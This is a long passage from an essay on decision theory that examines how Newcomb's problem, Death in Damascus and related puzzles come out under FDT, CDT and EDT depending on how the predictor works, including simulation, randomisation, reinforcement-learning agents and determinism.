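If some Scots share the chooser's decision function, FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor uses the figures for Scots. Suppose that 90 per cent of Scots one-box, including the 10 per cent who share her reasoning. If the predictor goes by the majority, the box is full either way, because 80 per cent would still one-box even if that group took both boxes. FDT therefore recommends taking both. If instead the predictor fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, the chooser's output changes that probability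 by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100,000. FDT then recommends one-boxing, and would do so as long as more than one Scot in a thousand shared her decision function. So even a prediction based only on nationality may depend on the chooser's function, if the figures come from people who reason as she does.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that there is no fact about how strong such dependence is. He asks whether his brother's algorithm would have returned something else if his own had, and raises the same question about an almost exact copy of himself and about two successive versions of a language model. Each algorithm is a mathematical function with a fixed output, so a world where one returned something else is impossible, and he sees no sense in asking how another would differ there. He concludes that FDT gives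 no answer unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

He considers using ordinary conditional probability instead, so that the chooser works out how likely a full box is given that her algorithm one-boxes. But if a predictor checks for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing, learning that her algorithm one-boxes makes it more likely that she lacks the gene, so she one-boxes, as EDT recommends. She could try counting only correlations with other algorithms and ignoring those with genes. But he then supposes that an algorithm checks whether she has a lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her algorithm is now correlated with another algorithm, so she refrains from smoking, which is the answer FDT was supposed to avoid.

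This argument shows that a measure of d cannot simply be a correlation. But the claim that FDT applies only to exact simulations goes too far. Two calculators may add in different ways, and we can still deduce that their answers agree because both add correctly. The same is true of a predictor who correctly deduces what a chooser's function returns. FDT's gap concerns processes that resemble the chooser's reasoning without computing its result. The standard prizes make this gap more serious, because a dependence of only 0.001 is enough to change the recommendation.

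### Which function a machine computes

MacAskill denies an assumption we have made so far, that there is a fact about whether a predictor computes the chooser's function. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the minus sign means what it means to us, this calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without, it computes the same function as ours. Nothing in the machine favours one reading over the other. MacAskill concludes that even when a predictor simulates the chooser, FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation of the simulation and two-boxing on another.

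Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about when a physical system counts as running a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves from state to state by fixed rules. As a rock passes through a series of physical states, we can label the first with the automaton's first state, the second with its second, and so on. By this standard, the rock has run the automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its molecules had the right structure.

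David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if distinct parts of it correspond to the parts of the computation, and if it would also have gone through the right states from other starting points and with other inputs. Labelling what actually happened is therefore not enough. Ordinary rocks and walls do not meet this standard for anything as complex as a word processor. Chalmers accepted that one system can implement several computations at once, but not that it implements all of them.

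Chalmers's standard separates a calculator from a display stuck on 7336, which would be wrong about almost any other sum. It also partly answers another of MacAskill's worries, that some process in the American economy might happen to be isomorphic to the FDT algorithm. A follower of FDT would then have to suppose that the economy changed along with her decision. A coincidental match between two sequences of states would not meet the standard. But the standard does not settle what the foreign minus sign means, because the calculator is right about every sum on one reading and systematically reverses the sign on the other.

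For someone choosing between boxes, the minus sign may be harmless. One of MacAskill's commenters imagines a simulation that gives its answers in French. The chooser can still compare the pair "one box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", since each of her outputs corresponds to one of the simulation's. We can add that something has to turn the simulation's final state into money in a box. If a different output from the chooser's function would have meant a different final state, and an empty box instead of a full one, then the contents depend on her function, whatever we call the final state.

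A comment on the post by Bentham's Bulldog develops this into a test that does not require deciding whether two algorithms are the same. Two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, the first in a red room and the second in a blue room. The first is written in C, and the second in a language that differs from C only in swapping capital and small letters. The first program supposes that its own computation ends in cooperation. If we swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, the result is still a valid record, so the same program would also cooperate in the blue room. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so the second program cooperates as well. The same reasoning applies to defection, so both programs make the same choice, and the first does better by cooperating.

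This answers the puzzle about notation well. It helps less with a near-copy, whose output the chooser can't infer with certainty from its own.

A follower of FDT might treat whether the predictor computes her function as one more uncertainty, and use her credence that it does as the value of p. Any value above 0.001 would then favor one-boxing. This is reasonable if there is a fact she doesn't know, such as which of two programs the predictor used. But if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether the predictor computes her function, she has nothing to be uncertain about and can't do the calculation.

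Demski replies that he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks whether a creature is suffering depends on which computations occur. Putnam aimed his argument at functionalism, which Neal assumes when he argues that a chooser might be the predictor's simulation. So a follower of CDT who takes one box for Neal's reason also relies on there being a fact about what a machine computes.

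### Supposing that a function returned something else

FDT would face another difficulty even if everyone agreed about which function the predictor computes. If the chooser's function returns "one box", it must do so, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that the function returned something it could not have returned. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good model of such suppositions.

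Mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they prove things by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, then if the function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million. The chooser's probabilities would also become incoherent, because she would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that her supposition is false.

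Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A follower of FDT also only needs to work out how this prediction would differ. The comparison is encouraging, but mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is true. A chooser who has already worked out what her function returns is in a harder position, because she has to suppose something she knows to be impossible.

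Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. Such agents exist, so this supposition is possible, and he does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the impossible one. His version removes the contradiction, but she would still have to decide what else to change along with her character, such as the prediction or her nationality.

Demski calls the difficulty grave and thinks that rival theories share it. He first argued that CDT must also deal with impossible suppositions, because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument. He also suggests that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two are running on separate computers. Schwarz denies that CDT has the problem. He argues that when a follower of CDT considers taking one box, she considers a possible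 situation in which her decision function returns that act.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT's recommendations but leaves the status of these suppositions to people who know the research better. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) also defends FDT, but accepts that it may be poorly defined and sketches a variant meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections.

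Schwarz also objects to how much FDT requires the chooser to suppose. A chooser who imagines FDT giving a different output must also imagine that everyone who ever followed FDT in the same situation acted differently. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and his life is much worse than it would be if he followed CDT.

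Under FDT, it matters that his father computed the same function and that the result affected him, even though his father was not predicting anything. One of Schwarz's readers objects that the story leads to a regress, since the father must have had a father who reasoned the same way, and so on back. Schwarz replies that he meant that the father only probably followed FDT, and that he sees no sense in which FDT's followers do better in that case.

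### What the predictor shows her model

Schwarz asks whether we may hold FDT's outputs for other problems fixed when we suppose that it returned a different output for one problem. If we may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

The same question arises in MacAskill's best-known case against FDT. A chooser must take one of two open boxes. She can see a bomb in Left, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the chooser and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right, and the chooser knows that she herself will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because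 if the chooser's function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

A commenter points out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw a bomb and a note, it received the same input as the chooser. Returning "Right" for this input costs the chooser $100 almost every time, while returning "Left" costs her no money but leads to her burning to death in one case in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends Left unless she would pay more than 100 trillion trillion dollars to avoid that death.

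If the simulation saw no bomb, its input was different from the chooser's. It would surely have taken Left, so the bomb can only be there because the predictor made a mistake. The function's output for someone who can see a bomb had no effect on the prediction. FDT then recommends Right, as long as we may change the output for one input without changing the other. The recommendation depends on what the predictor showed the simulation, even though her accuracy and her simulation of the chooser could be the same in both versions.

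For the first version, MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain what each option will bring her should take the one that brings her most. Defenders compare his reasoning to blaming people for boarding a plane that later crashed. The comparison is weak because the passengers did not know the plane would crash, whereas the chooser can see the bomb.

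A better case for FDT is Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit. Someone is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether people are lying. Once they reach the city, paying brings her no further benefit, so Guaranteed Payoffs favours keeping the money. But if she knows in advance that she will keep it, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. FDT recommends paying, because the driver's judgement of her honesty depends on what her decision function returns in the city. If the driver gave lifts only to Scots, because most Scots pay, FDT would recommend keeping the $1,000 unless enough of those Scots shared her decision function.

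## A predictor that cannot foresee coin tosses or long calculations

A chooser can leave her choice to a coin, or to a calculation whose result she does not yet know. A figure such as "99 per cent accurate" usually describes how often a predictor is right about people who decide for themselves. We cannot tell from it whether the predictor can foresee a coin toss, and under some theories that determines whether a toss is worth paying for.

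Suppose there are two doors, and the predictor has put $1,000 behind whichever one it thinks you will not open. It is right 99 per cent of the time about people who choose a door deliberately. For $10, you can toss a coin and open the door the coin selects. If the predictor cannot foresee the toss, EDT assigns these values:

V(tossing) = 0.5 × $1,000 − $10 = $490

V(choosing a door) = 0.01 × $1,000 = $10

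EDT therefore recommends paying for the coin. If the predictor can foresee coin tosses as accurately as deliberate choices, paying for the coin is worth 0.01 × $1,000 − $10 = $0, and EDT instead recommends choosing a door. The predictor's accuracy about deliberate choices is the same in both cases.

CDT never recommends paying. Let p be your probability that the money is behind the left door. Opening the left door is worth p × $1,000 and opening the right door is worth (1 − p) × $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more, while using the coin is worth at most $490. FDT agrees with EDT if the predictor models your decision function, and with CDT if the predictor relies on something else, such as a tendency of left-handed people to open the left door.

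### Death in Damascus

The doors are a variant of Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for you there. You survive only if you are in the other city. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* explains that if you notice yourself deciding to stay in Damascus, you conclude that staying is fatal and Aleppo would be safe, and that you conclude the opposite if you notice yourself leaving for Aleppo. Under CDT, each city looks worse as you become more likely to choose it.

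Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death* adds the option of paying a small fee to choose the city by a coin toss that Death cannot foresee. CDT does not recommend paying, for the same reason as with the doors. Ahmed thinks that paying is obviously rational, since it raises your chance of survival from almost nothing to one half, and concludes that CDT is false. Defenders of CDT have not found this easy to answer. Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* uses risk aversion to defend CDT in a similar problem, but accepts that Ahmed's example shows that risk aversion alone is not enough.

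Another defence depends on what a follower of CDT would actually do. In one common model of deliberation, she gradually becomes more inclined towards whichever option currently looks better, and revises her beliefs about Death as she goes. She ends up evenly divided between the cities and certain not to buy the toss. Something other than deliberation then has to break the tie, and because she cannot foresee the result, it works like a coin toss she doesn't have to pay for.

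The blog post *Dicing with death*, which has the same title as Ahmed's paper, points out that Death might be able to foresee the coin, the tie-break, both or neither. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee is d, the average results are as follows.

| What Death can foresee | A follower of CDT who stays undecided | A follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
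| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. In the first two, someone who follows CDT does better, since she gets an unpredictable choice without paying for it. Death could be equally accurate in all four rows about people who decide firmly on a city.

The post argues that CDT does not recommend staying undecided in the third row either. If Death can foresee the tie-break, an undecided person is certain to die, so any definite choice looks better than remaining undecided. But once she is sure she will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better, because it offers the same chance of survival without the fee. So none of her options is stable. The post accepts this conclusion but admits that the result is awkward. It suggests that decision theory may have no advice to give here, or that it needs an extra rule for choosing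 among unstable options, of which tossing the coin is the best.

To make this more attractive, the post supposes that you lose your arms if you toss. If you were confident that you would toss, you could go straight to Aleppo instead, with the same chance of survival, and keep your arms. This is true, but Aleppo looks that safe only while you expect not to choose it. People who go there for this reason nearly always die, while half of those who toss survive. Anyone persuaded by that kind of comparison to take one box in Newcomb's problem will find it equally persuasive here.

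In *On Dicing with Death*, a dissertation defending CDT, Lu doubts that the third row is possible. Lu considers two ways Death might foresee the tie-break. Death might use statistics about your past behaviour, but you have never been in this situation before. Or he might simulate your reasoning, but the simulation would get only as far as the tie.

Both objections are too quick. Death could have statistics about other people, and a sufficiently detailed simulation would include whatever breaks the tie in the brain. People are also poor at behaving randomly, and Aaronson's program predicted their key presses correctly 70 per cent of the time. If Death could guess tie-breaks that well, staying undecided would be worth 3 on average, compared with 5 − d for the coin. The third row is therefore realistic in a weaker form, but these ordinary methods would not make Death almost infallible.

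Lu also uses two versions of a penalty kick to try to explain why paying seems rational. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of shots, and you have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. In one version, he watches your muscles as you shoot. Pressing the button at the last moment makes what he has seen useless, so CDT recommends using the gadget. In the other version, he chooses a side when you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. CDT recommends against using the gadget, because nothing you do can now affect which way he dives.

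Lu suspects that people who would pay for the toss in Ahmed's case are imagining the goalkeeper with open eyes. This plausibly explains why the toss appeals to some of them. But EDT recommends the gadget in both versions, since a random kick scores half the time and a deliberate one only once in a hundred. Anyone who still wants to press the button after hearing that the goalkeeper's eyes are closed has not confused the two cases.

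### Participants who randomise

Nozick's Being leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise their choice. To follow this rule, it needs to foresee only that you will toss a coin, not how the coin will land. Neal considers the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

The rule does have a use, because a predictor that cannot foresee random events still needs a policy for people who rely on them. Suppose it can tell exactly how likely you are to take one box, and you set that probability at 51 per cent. Your expected winnings then depend on how it treats people who randomise.

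| How the predictor treats people who randomise | Chance that your opaque box is full | Your expected winnings | What EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty (Nozick) | 0% | $490 | Always take one box |
| Predicts the likelier act | 100% | $1,000,490 | Take one box just over half the time |
| Fills the box with the same probability (Aaronson) | 51% | $510,490 | Always take one box |

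All three predictors are always right about people who don't randomise. If a predictor goes by the likelier act, you can take one box with a probability just over one half, which keeps the million and still collects the extra $1,000 almost half the time. Nozick's rule prevents this, and so does Aaronson's, which Neal mentions. Under Aaronson's rule, CDT recommends always taking both boxes, so the two theories still conflict. But the predictor is right only half the time about someone who is equally likely to choose either option.

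Randomising also causes a problem for the requirement that accuracy be the same for each act. Neal supposes that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly, and fills the box only for the first group. Of every 100 participants, 50 take one box, and 40 of these are in the first group, so the predictor is correct for 80 per cent of one-boxers. It is also correct for 80 per cent of two-boxers.

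But the figure of 80 per cent for each act is wrong for any participant who has settled on a probability. Someone who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can work out that her box is full. The prediction is then certain to be right if her random device selects one box and certain to be wrong if it selects both. Before she consults the device, the prediction has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and Neal suggests requiring only this weaker condition when participants can randomise unpredictably. However, EDT's usual argument for one-boxing needs the probability of a full box given each act, which the weaker condition does not provide. Since this participant knows that her box is full, EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the device selects.

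Whether a choice is predictable depends on how the predictor works. Neal describes a participant who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She is unlikely to know the answer until she adds them, so the choice is effectively random to her. A predictor that relies on her age and education could not foresee it, but a detailed simulation of her thoughts would do the same sum and get the same answer. To foresee a real coin toss, the predictor would also have to simulate the coin and the room. If the predictor uses several unreliable simulations, a little randomising can even benefit the participant, as Neal's three-simulation example showed.

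### Newcomblike decision processes

Computer science has a general model for cases in which a predictor knows your probabilities but not the result of your coin toss. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which the results of an act depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the act. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to choose each act in each state. In the more familiar Markov decision process, the results depend only on the state and the act.

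Their everyday example is a self-driving car. On a given day, other drivers cannot tell whether the car's software has chosen a careful or an aggressive style. But if they know that cars of this type are nearly always careful, they may cut in front of such cars more often. An experiment that picked the style at random each morning would miss this effect, because other drivers would respond the same way whichever style was picked.

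In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p, and the box is full with the same probability. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and nothing otherwise, while two-boxing pays 15 or 5. The expected rewards are

one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But always taking one box is the policy that pays the most, 10, and always taking both pays the least, 5.

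Bell and colleagues study programs that learn by trial and error, estimating the value of each act from past rewards and increasingly choosing the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a program's policy settles down and its estimates become accurate, the final policy must be *ratifiable*: every act it sometimes chooses must be the best act given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A program that starts by taking one box, except when it occasionally experiments, finds that taking both yields a reward of 15 rather than 10. It then takes both boxes more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often.

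In most versions of the problem, as they note, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version. If the predictor is accurate, the same program would usually find the opaque box empty when it occasionally tried two-boxing, so it would learn to take one box. The two predictors could be equally accurate about agents that never randomise, yet the program would learn to take one box with this predictor and both boxes with the other.

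In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is the best one instead of the worst. If survival is worth 10 and the agent stays in Damascus with probability q, its expected reward is 20q(1 − q). This is highest, at 5, when q is one half, which is the ratifiable policy. So we can't judge how well a policy does by whether it is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still dispute whether rational choices have to be ratifiable.

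A program may also fail to reach a ratifiable policy, although they prove that one always exists if the results change continuously with the policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A program that almost always chooses whichever city currently looks better can never settle on that policy, so it never settles on any. In their experiments, a program whose probabilities changed more smoothly with its estimates did better. In a version where dying in Aleppo was worth 5, the best policy was to go there two thirds of the time, and the program reliably learned to do so if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

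Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which even this smoother kind of program almost certainly never settles. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the program's probabilities, when a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good. In their simulations, the programs kept moving from one act to another, but the researchers have not proved that this would go on for ever.

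### A chooser who can compute the prediction

A coin toss may be unpredictable to both the predictor and the chooser, but anyone who can finish a long calculation in time can know its result. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post that draws on Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev, discusses a chooser who has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate its forecast before she chooses. In this problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", her extra computing power appears to make her worse off.

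Suppose the predictor cannot run through her reasoning step by step, but can still reason about it. It concludes that she will calculate its forecast, learn what is in the opaque box and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. She does as predicted and gets $1,000. If she had been unable to do the calculation and inclined to take one box, she would probably have won $1 million.

Once she knows the forecast, she knows what the box contains, just as if it were transparent. Neal reports that supporters of both EDT and CDT widely accept two-boxing in that situation. But EDT gives her a reason not to do the calculation. If the predictor can foresee whether she will do it, declining and then taking one box is good news about what the box contains, and doing it is bad news. CDT gives her no reason to avoid the calculation or to pay for it, since it recommends taking both boxes whatever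 the result.

When a chooser knows the forecast, the predictor's accuracy can also depend on how she responds to it rather than on the predictor's skill. Neal considers someone who takes one box if the opaque box is empty and both boxes if it is full, so that every forecast about her is wrong. Someone who takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty makes every forecast right, even one made by tossing a coin.

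Computing power also limits which methods could produce the stated accuracy. Suppose the predictor's whole calculation takes a million steps, and the chooser runs all of it and then takes at least one more step to make her choice. Simulating her step by step would take more than a million steps, so the predictor cannot have done it. At most one of them can simulate the other completely, so it is contradictory to suppose both that the predictor is accurate because it simulates the chooser's every step and that she can work out its forecast by simulating its every step.

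The predictor could still be right by using a shortcut, as it was when it reasoned that she would take both boxes. The forum post proves a more exact result about programs that choose by searching for mathematical proofs. When the predictor has more computing power and the chooser has stronger axioms, she takes one box and finds it full. When the chooser has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms, she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. According to a comment on the post, she cannot prove from her axioms in the second case that the predictor's are consistent, so one could argue that she is right to take both boxes. The outcome then depends on what she can prove about the predictor, as well as on which of them has more computing power.

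### Betting on the prediction

A chooser who can bet on whether the prediction was right may be impossible to predict by ordinary means, even if she has no coin or computer. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the LessWrong forum, adds a ticket to the story that costs $1 and pays $11 if you survive. Suppose you follow a version of CDT that does not revise your beliefs while you decide, and you initially think Death is equally likely to be in either city. The ticket then seems worth more than $1, so you buy it when you choose a city. Afterwards you expect to meet Death there, so you sell the ticket back for a cent and lose 99 cents. Revising your beliefs as you deliberate does not solve the problem, because neither city is a stable choice.

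Ahmed's 2014 book describes a more elaborate case called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 if it was and lose $75 if it wasn't. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 if it was and lose $25 if it wasn't.

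| Your plan | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. Once you have chosen your boxes, both EDT and CDT recommend betting that the predictor was right, for an average gain of $5. But whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting that the predictor was right gets you $50 less than taking both and betting that it was wrong. Likewise, taking both boxes and betting that it was right gets you $50 less than taking one and betting that it was wrong.

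Two-boxers often tell one-boxers that they could have done better, since taking both boxes would have brought another $1,000. Ahmed argues that someone who applies CDT at each stage of Newcomb insurance is open to the same criticism. If he is right, the criticism cannot be a reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

Neal replies that no realistic predictor could create this problem. He considers a follower of CDT who compares whole plans before she starts. Only the two plans that end in betting against the predictor remain, because each of the others is worse than one of these in both columns. If p is her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, these two plans are worth

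take one box: $75

take both boxes: 175p − 25(1 − p) = 200p − 25

Taking one box and taking both have equal value when p is one half. If she leans towards one box, p rises and taking both looks better, while if she leans towards both, p falls and taking one looks better.

Neal imagines a chooser with a button that switches her choice back and forth, and a timer that makes her current choice final at a moment she cannot foresee. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice is effectively random. If the predictor cannot foresee that choice, the prediction is independent of it. When p, the probability that the predictor predicts one box, is one half, the prediction is then right half the time however likely she is to take one box, so the predictor cannot be 80 per cent accurate.

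To do better, the predictor would have to foresee exactly when she presses the button, which might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could do this. Ordinary statistics could in principle give a predictor 80 per cent accuracy in the standard problem, but not in this one.

If the predictor simulates her, she may be the simulated person. Neal calculates that a follower of CDT should then take one box and bet that the prediction was right, as EDT also recommends. With a nearly perfect predictor, this plan is worth almost $125 and remains the best even after she settles on it. But he doubts that such a simulation is possible, because her deliberation is so unstable that tiny errors could change its outcome.

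Neal's argument applies only to people who reason in this unstable way. If the predictor is 80 per cent accurate, then under EDT, taking one box and betting on the predictor is worth $85, more than any other plan, so a follower of EDT has no reason to waver. A predictor could use statistics to forecast her choice, as long as they came from people who knew about the bet.

Not every follower of CDT has to keep changing her mind, either. She might realise from the start that she will end up betting that the prediction was right. She would then take one box if she thought the predictor had probably expected that, and both boxes otherwise. Her decision would make her more confident in her first guess about the prediction, and a predictor that knew this guess could forecast her choice. Neal also describes this reasoning, but doubts that a careful chooser would let a first guess decide her choice.

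## A predictor that relies on the future or on the laws of nature

A predictor that could see the future could predict a person's choice even if she tossed coins or kept changing her mind, and so could a predictor that could deduce every event from a complete description of the past and the laws of nature. These two predictors could have the same perfect record, but CDT recommends one-boxing with the first and, as most of its defenders understand it, two-boxing with the second.

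### A choice that causes the prediction

If the predictor looks into the future, sees which boxes you take and stocks the opaque box to match, your choice causes the box to be full or empty. Philosophers call this backward causation because the effect comes before the cause. The timing of an effect doesn't matter in CDT, so CDT recommends one-boxing, as it does when the Being waits for you to announce your decision.

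CDT can recommend one-boxing even if you are not sure that the predictor sees the future. Let b be your credence that it does and never makes a mistake, and assume that otherwise your choice has no effect on the box. As with a hidden trapdoor that never fails, one-boxing brings $999,000 more than two-boxing if the predictor sees the future and $1,000 less if it does not, so CDT recommends one-boxing when b exceeds 0.001. The probabilities of a trapdoor and of seeing the future add up, so someone who gives each a probability of 0.06 per cent should take one box. If the predictor's view of the future is right only 90 per cent of the time, the threshold for b rises to 0.00125.

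In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) described a being that, as far as you know, has never been wrong about your choices. He also stipulated that your actual decision does not help explain the prediction. This rules out a predictor that sees the decision. Without the stipulation, the act could influence what is in the box, and the dominance argument would not apply.

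Some writers think that a past prediction can depend on a present choice without being caused by it. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) defends one-boxing on the grounds that God's knowledge depends counterfactually on what people will do. If you were to take both boxes, God would have known that you would. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, build a theory of games on the same idea. They compare this dependence to the correlation between measurements on two entangled photons, which they regard as non-causal. In their view, one-boxers assume the prediction depends on the choice in this way, two-boxers assume it does not, and both are rational.

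The best-known versions of CDT evaluate an act by what *would* happen if you performed it. Under these versions, someone who followed CDT and agreed with Fourny and his colleagues would take one box without believing in backward causation. Defenders of CDT usually prevent this by holding the past fixed when they suppose a different present act. That rule works well for most predictors, but it causes problems when the laws of nature are deterministic.

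There may also be no fully objective answer to whether a choice causes an earlier prediction. Price (2011) uses Newcomb problems to motivate a modest subjectivism about causation. If he is right, knowing everything about how the predictor works might not settle what b should be.

### What a perfect record supports

Leslie (1991) describes a chooser who has faced the boxes 20,000 times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, the opaque box contained a message from a "Professor Laplace", who had predicted his choice correctly.

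An ordinary predictor would be right about random choices only half the time. If the only alternative is a predictor that sees the future, each correct prediction of a random choice doubles the odds that the predictor sees the future. Someone who initially gave this one chance in a billion would put its probability above the threshold of 0.001 after 20 correct predictions in a row. Only someone who gave it no chance at all, as Nozick's stipulation requires, could see thousands of correct predictions without changing her mind.

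But the record supports every method that never fails, including one suggested by the professor's name. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, and could deduce the whole future from them. Each success supports this method as much as it supports seeing the future through backward causation, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. If these are the only two methods left, a follower of CDT who takes both boxes in Laplace's case should do so here only if she began by thinking his method at least 999 times as likely as backward causation. Many people would think so, but they would have to rely on their views about physics, because the predictor's record doesn't favour either method over the other.

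### Bets on the past and on the laws

Laws are deterministic if, together with a complete description of the world at one time, they fix everything that happens at every other time. A predictor that used such laws to work through each step of your thinking might be simulating you, which would be a separate reason to one-box under CDT. Arif Ahmed avoided this complication by leaving out the predictor and having the agent bet directly on the past.

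In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes one of Ahmed's bets, in which you are certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, entails that you will keep your hand down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

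If you regard P as beyond your influence and give it probability p, CDT values raising your hand at 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11p − 10, so it recommends raising your hand whatever p is. But P is false if you raise your hand and true if you keep it down, so everyone who raises a hand loses $1 and everyone who doesn't wins $1. Ahmed and Kment conclude that you should keep your hand down.

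Schwarz is not persuaded. In Ahmed's original wording, the bet is on the proposition that the past causes you to lower your hand. That proposition implies that you will lower it, so it is not clear that the proposition's truth is outside your control.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, avoids this difficulty with a proposition that is entirely about the year 1900. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. Let H say that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state which, if D is true, guarantees that you raise your hand now. Elga considers two problems with the same two acts:

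- In *Betting on the laws*, raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right.
- In *Newcomb on the past*, you receive a large prize if H is true, and a small prize if you keep your hand down. With prizes of $1 million and $1,000, the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem. Raising your hand corresponds to one-boxing, and H to the opaque box being full.

Elga thinks that a follower of CDT should want to endorse D in the first problem and keep her hand down in the second. To work out what either act would bring about, she has to suppose that she performs it. If D is true, supposing that her hand does something other than what it actually does requires supposing that the past or the laws are different too.

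Suppose she is 90 per cent confident of D and holds the laws fixed. H is then at least 90 per cent likely if she supposes that she raises her hand, and at most 10 per cent likely if she supposes that she keeps it down. She endorses D, as she should, but she becomes a one-boxer in *Newcomb on the past*, because she now values raising her hand at $900,000 or more and keeping it down at $101,000 or less.

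Suppose instead that she holds the past fixed, with H at 50 per cent. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true. If she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false. Either way, D is at most 50 per cent likely. She two-boxes, but she has no reason to endorse a theory she thinks is 90 per cent likely to be true.

Elga proves that no other way of supposing an act avoids the conflict. The letters below stand for the probabilities the agent gives to each combination when she supposes each act.

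| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark the combinations that the definition of H makes impossible. She endorses D only if D is more likely to be true when she supposes raising her hand than false when she supposes keeping it down:

a > d + f

She prefers to keep her hand down in *Newcomb on the past*, however large the first prize and however small the second, only if H is no more likely when she supposes raising her hand:

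a + b ≤ d

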